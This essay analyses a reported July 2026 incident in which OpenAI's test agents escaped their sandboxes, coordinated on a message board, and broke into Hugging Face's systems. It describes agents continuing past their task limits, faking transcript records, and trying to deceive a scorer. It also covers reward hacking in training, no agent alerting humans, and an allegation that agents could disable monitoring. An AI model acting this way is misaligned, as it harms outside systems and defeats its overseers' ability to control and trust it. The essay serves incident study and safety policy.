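OpenAI blames misaligned models for the attack that its agents carried out against Hugging Face in July 2026, while the State of California blames OpenAI's decisions. Two long reports, published on 26 August, give enough detail to run the procedure before accepting either explanation. OpenAI's report covers the security failure and its remedies. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt was on contract from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

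### What the agents did

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. To measure the models' full ability, it ran them without the safeguards against hacking that it adds for customers. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

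The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which should have been alone in a sandbox. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 later attacked Hugging Face. Many of the 1,200 had impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to use could not produce the required result. The test's developers had not intended these tasks to be impossible.

From 11 to 13 July, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied private data and code. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion without OpenAI's help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

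The two reports differ on the motive. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think most of them wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Within hours of first exchanging messages, the agents had worked out answers that would have passed. They didn't submit them because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI had set up no such check. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the solutions better would not have prevented the attack.

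OpenAI set the goal of solving each task using one specified flaw, and the agents chose how to achieve it, so most of the attack involved medium autonomy. But some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and one reasoned that this would be altruistic because it would never see the result. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to do this, so those steps look more like high autonomy. One researcher suggested that because OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate, they might have treated each other's requests as instructions, but this question was outside the scope of Wijk and colleagues' investigation.

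### Seven weeks of warnings

The causal chain starts well before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent exchanging messages and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
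| 7 July | Testing resumes on a rebuilt version of the service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the intrusion |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the June alert. The restart on 7 July is at least as important, because by then staff knew that agents had taken control of a service. Staff had repaired the flaws they knew about, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand how significant the messages were.

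### Testing the human links

The July attack would not have happened without ExploitGym. Some other intrusion still might have, because agents in unrelated training runs had already used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials in May. Whether the choice of test caused the harm therefore depends on whether "the harm" means this attack or any misuse of Hugging Face.

OpenAI could also have run the test with its normal safeguards. It later found that the set-up it uses for customers can cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. If that reduction applied evenly, about seven of the 700 attackers would have remained, which might still have been enough. A single agent made the first two breakthroughs against Hugging Face and shared them with the rest.

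**The faulty tasks.** No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, yet this 22 percent supplied 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was thus about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

This is strong evidence that the unsolved tasks contributed, but it doesn't prove that the attack wouldn't have happened without them. Some of the tasks may have been very hard rather than impossible, and agents were also more likely to join the message board the longer they worked. Running the same model on only solvable tasks would help settle the question, but OpenAI has restricted access to the model, and Wijk and colleagues could not query it.

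**Weak isolation** was clearly a necessary link, because agents without a route to the internet could not have reached Hugging Face. But no particular weakness was necessary, because in early July OpenAI closed the routes it knew about, and the agents found another within days.

If OpenAI had kept the test off until it understood the messages, the attack would probably not have happened in July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Neither report identifies who approved the restart or what that person knew, so an outsider can't tell whether the failure was in judgment or communication.

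The agents mistakenly believed that the scorer would check how they got their answers. If OpenAI had told them otherwise, most would probably have submitted their answers and stopped. The mistake was therefore probably a but-for cause of the attack. But telling agents that they can cheat without consequences would be a terrible safety measure.

The attack also depended on credentials that users had left exposed and on flaws in Hugging Face's systems. Both belong in the causal record, although nobody would call Hugging Face the main culprit.

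### Testing the machine links

**Continuing after recognising the limits.** Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reasons for continuing. Another called the activity malicious and did not join, but the attack went ahead without it. The attack did not depend on any single agent joining, except perhaps the few that made the breakthroughs.

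The answer changes if the test removes a tendency from the whole model. If the research model had reliably stopped at the limits of its task, about 95 percent of the attackers would have stopped. Roughly 35 agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol would have remained, and nobody knows whether they could have broken in without the others. Sol agents did repeat some steps of the attack after the research model had found them.

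The agents showed some restraint. One proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but another vetoed this as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security. The first agent obeyed. It is strange that they ruled out an email during a break-in, but the episode suggests that training can give a model limits it respects even while ignoring other limits.

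**Coordination.** Agents divided up the work, assigned one another tasks and shared what they found. Wijk and colleagues believe the group did things no single agent could have done, but they couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Without coordination, the attack would surely have been smaller, but the evidence is too thin to show whether it would have happened at all.

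**Hiding evidence.** Agents faked records in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7 percent. All the examples Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments aimed at the scorer, and there is no sign that they delayed OpenAI's response, so the faked records probably did not help cause the attack. The attack probably did result partly from the agents' goal of deceiving the scorer, which was their reason for going to Hugging Face.

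OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with the faked records in the transcripts, unless the two reports are about different logs. The disagreement matters for proposals, such as Yao's, that courts treat an agent's log as the primary evidence.

No agent told a human what was happening. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered it, and some of those agents saw no way to do so. An early report might have stopped the attack, but staff had already let the test continue after their own security tool alerted them.

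Human decisions also contributed to these machine links. OpenAI found that cheating became more common during the training that produced the research model, and that the training sometimes rewarded it. In one exercise, an agent copied a reference answer it was not supposed to see and received a positive reward. Different training might have produced a model that stopped. Nobody has tested this, and Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI excluded the question.

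### Would monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI says that its current monitoring system, which reads models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, would have alerted its security team "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI used such monitoring mainly for internal coding work and did not use it in this research test.

A monitor could plausibly have caught the attack in time. Agents reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July and first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers about 76 hours later, at 4:38 a.m. on 11 July. They also wrote openly about their plans, which would have given a monitor plenty to find.

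But Wijk and colleagues did not check the claim. They hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, and their agreement didn't cover the effectiveness of safeguards. OpenAI also gives no figure for false alarms. If the monitor wrongly flagged one run in a thousand, a test with 30,000 runs would produce 30 false alarms, and tired staff might start to dismiss alarms. OpenAI developed its current methods knowing what had gone wrong, so catching the same behaviour in old records is easier than catching something new.

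An alert also has to lead someone to act. The June alert gave OpenAI two weeks' notice, but the test continued. OpenAI therefore now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. An alert on 8 or 9 July would probably have prevented the attack if this rule had been in force. Otherwise, the test might have continued, as it did after the June alert.

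Agents may also be able to disable their monitors. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI discovered in the autumn that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The claim about July assumes that the monitor would have stayed on.

### The legal category and the likely biases

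The attack on Hugging Face, the best-known AI incident of the year, fits poorly into California's reporting law, SB 53. Nobody died or was injured, and nobody has shown a billion dollars of damage, so the only category left is for a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The agents did try to deceive a scorer. The law exempts tests designed to elicit such deception, but ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, so the exemption might not apply. The state would still have to argue that an automated scorer counts as a control and that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

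Whether the attack was foreseeable depends largely on how it is described. Nobody could have predicted that hundreds of agents would attack Hugging Face to learn about a check that did not exist. It was foreseeable, though, that agents in a hacking test might get online and misuse other people's systems, and that description is specific enough to guide precautions. By July, OpenAI had already seen agents go online without permission.

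Two of the earlier checks for bias are especially useful here, and the first is to change the level of detail. "Seven hundred agents attacked" and "two OpenAI models attacked" describe the same event, but the first sounds more like a crowd acting on its own. Carro and Lagnado found that splitting one AI system into two parts lowered the user's causal rating, so describing the attackers as 700 agents might similarly lower OpenAI's.

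The second check is to hide the outcome. The on-call staff who let the test continue in June now look careless, and they could easily become a moral crumple zone for the people who set up the test and approved the restart. An investigator could show the June alert to security staff at another company, without telling them what happened later, and ask what they would have done.

### California's account and OpenAI's

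California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The suit relies on the state's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful and deceptive business practices, and its public nuisance law.

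The suit also covers the 80-plus losses of control that OpenAI allegedly acknowledged. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas about them with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If the allegations are true, the missing records could show whether the July attack was an unlucky combination of faults, as OpenAI's phrase "outlier scenario" suggests, or the largest example of a routine problem.

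OpenAI replied that it had worked to understand and address "misaligned model activity", and that the suit seems to single it out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified. Other laboratories, including Anthropic, have had such incidents. But the reply may help California argue that the danger was foreseeable, because a danger is easier to foresee when every laboratory recognises it, at least if OpenAI recognised it before July.

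Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other groups joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. It describes attacks by models that "acted without human intervention", but the groups are asking a court to restrain the companies.

| | California | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | OpenAI's decision to test dangerous models without proper safeguards | Misaligned behaviour in an unusual combination of circumstances |
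| Measures | Court-ordered changes, civil penalties, and repayment of money or profits | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring, more alignment training and clearer rules for responding to incidents |
| What they leave open | How to train a model that stops at the limits of its task; what other companies do | Who approved the restart; whether commercial pressure played a part; how to keep impossible tasks out of other tests |

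Of OpenAI's measures, only the alignment training follows directly from blaming the models. The rest would also make sense if the company had blamed itself. OpenAI has also stopped running ExploitGym internally. It identifies impossible tasks as a significant reason why the agents misbehaved, but its plan contains no step for finding such tasks in other tests.

California's most useful remedy is probably the court order. The civil penalty is $2,500 per violation, so if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each of the two named defendants would pay $200,000, which would hardly affect OpenAI's decisions. The sum could be much larger if the court counted violations differently, for instance by the number of people misled. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's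 experiments. Calabresi's test supports the same conclusion, because OpenAI could isolate one experiment far more cheaply than every company on the internet could defend against it.

Other states have become involved. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the model as one that OpenAI "released" in July. OpenAI says only a few of its own staff used the research model. The difference affects the remedy, because checks on customers could help with a released model but would not have helped here.

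In a newsletter, California Attorney General Rob Bonta accused OpenAI of putting "growth and speed ahead of safety" (quoted in The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). At the start of December 2026, the state's lawsuit was less than three weeks old and its allegations had not yet gone to trial.

### Who should investigate the next one

METR wants independent researchers to investigate, after serious incidents, why the AI systems involved misbehaved. Shortly before its work at OpenAI began, it published a post on what such an investigation could cover. Besides reconstructing what happened, investigators would ask whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour and could correct it. Wijk and colleagues could not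 pursue any of these last three questions at OpenAI.

Their experience shows how much access such work requires. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. OpenAI later estimated that these held only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. They asked for a broader set that they could check for completeness, and on their third visit they received nearly all of it. They learned only then that agents had successfully faked records. If they had stopped after the planned two days, they would have missed this finding, which was one of their most important.

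The three investigators also needed the agents' unedited reasoning, interviews with OpenAI's researchers and about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. METR took no other payment. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found errors in its work and overly charitable readings of the agents' conduct, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

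OpenAI's terms are open to criticism. The company chose the dates covered, which left out the warnings in May and the break-in to its own systems on 19 July. It could remove any non-public information from the published report. It also excluded its safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned remedies from the agreement, although these are where a company most needs an outside check. Wijk and colleagues report that they lost nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They stand by those conclusions but acknowledge that wanting companies to keep inviting outsiders affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also noted that OpenAI still had not disclosed some things.

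Still, three invited researchers saw about 1,300 transcripts, while California says its subpoenas produced very little. Outsiders got more evidence through voluntary access but had more freedom to choose the questions when they used legal powers. A law could combine these advantages by requiring a developer to admit qualified investigators after a serious loss of control and letting a regulator set the dates and decide disputes over redactions. Investigators could then study the 7 July restart as closely as the agents' messages.

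### Choosing the measures

Isolation should come first, because the attack clearly couldn't have happened unless isolation failed, and because it works whether the fault lies in the model, the tasks or the staff. It needs at least two barriers that don't depend on the same service, since the agents got past one barrier soon after OpenAI repaired it. The rule of pausing by default comes next. Labs would lose little more than some testing time, and the rule would have applied to the June alert as well.

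Better training is slower and less certain, but OpenAI will need it for agents that work on the open internet. Checking for impossible tasks takes little effort by comparison. A test could also give an agent credit for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, which would give it an alternative to cheating.

| Link | Was it necessary? | Who could break it | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking test without customer safeguards | Yes, for this attack | OpenAI's test managers | Start with a few agents, and expand only after the isolation has held |
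| Impossible tasks | Probably | ExploitGym's developers; OpenAI | Screen the tasks, and give credit for correctly reporting an impossible one |
| Weak isolation | Yes | OpenAI's security staff; its software suppliers | Use independent barriers, and remove services that agents share |
| No monitoring of reasoning | Probably, if staff would have acted on an alert | OpenAI's safety and security staff | Monitor every test that uses tools, and pause unless staff can clear an alert |
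| Missed warnings and the restart | Probably | OpenAI's incident responders and executives | Require a named person to review all earlier alerts before a restart |
| Flaws and exposed credentials at Hugging Face | Yes | Hugging Face; its users | Repair the flaws and cancel exposed credentials |
| Continuing after recognising the limits | Yes for the models together; usually not for one agent | OpenAI's training teams | Stop rewarding cheating, and test whether models stop |
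| Coordination among agents | Yes for the scale; unknown for the break-in | OpenAI's training and security teams | Test agents in groups, and block unapproved communication |
| Faked records | Probably not | OpenAI's security staff | Keep the master log where agents cannot alter it |
| No report to a human | Unknown | OpenAI's test managers | Give agents a direct way to alert staff |
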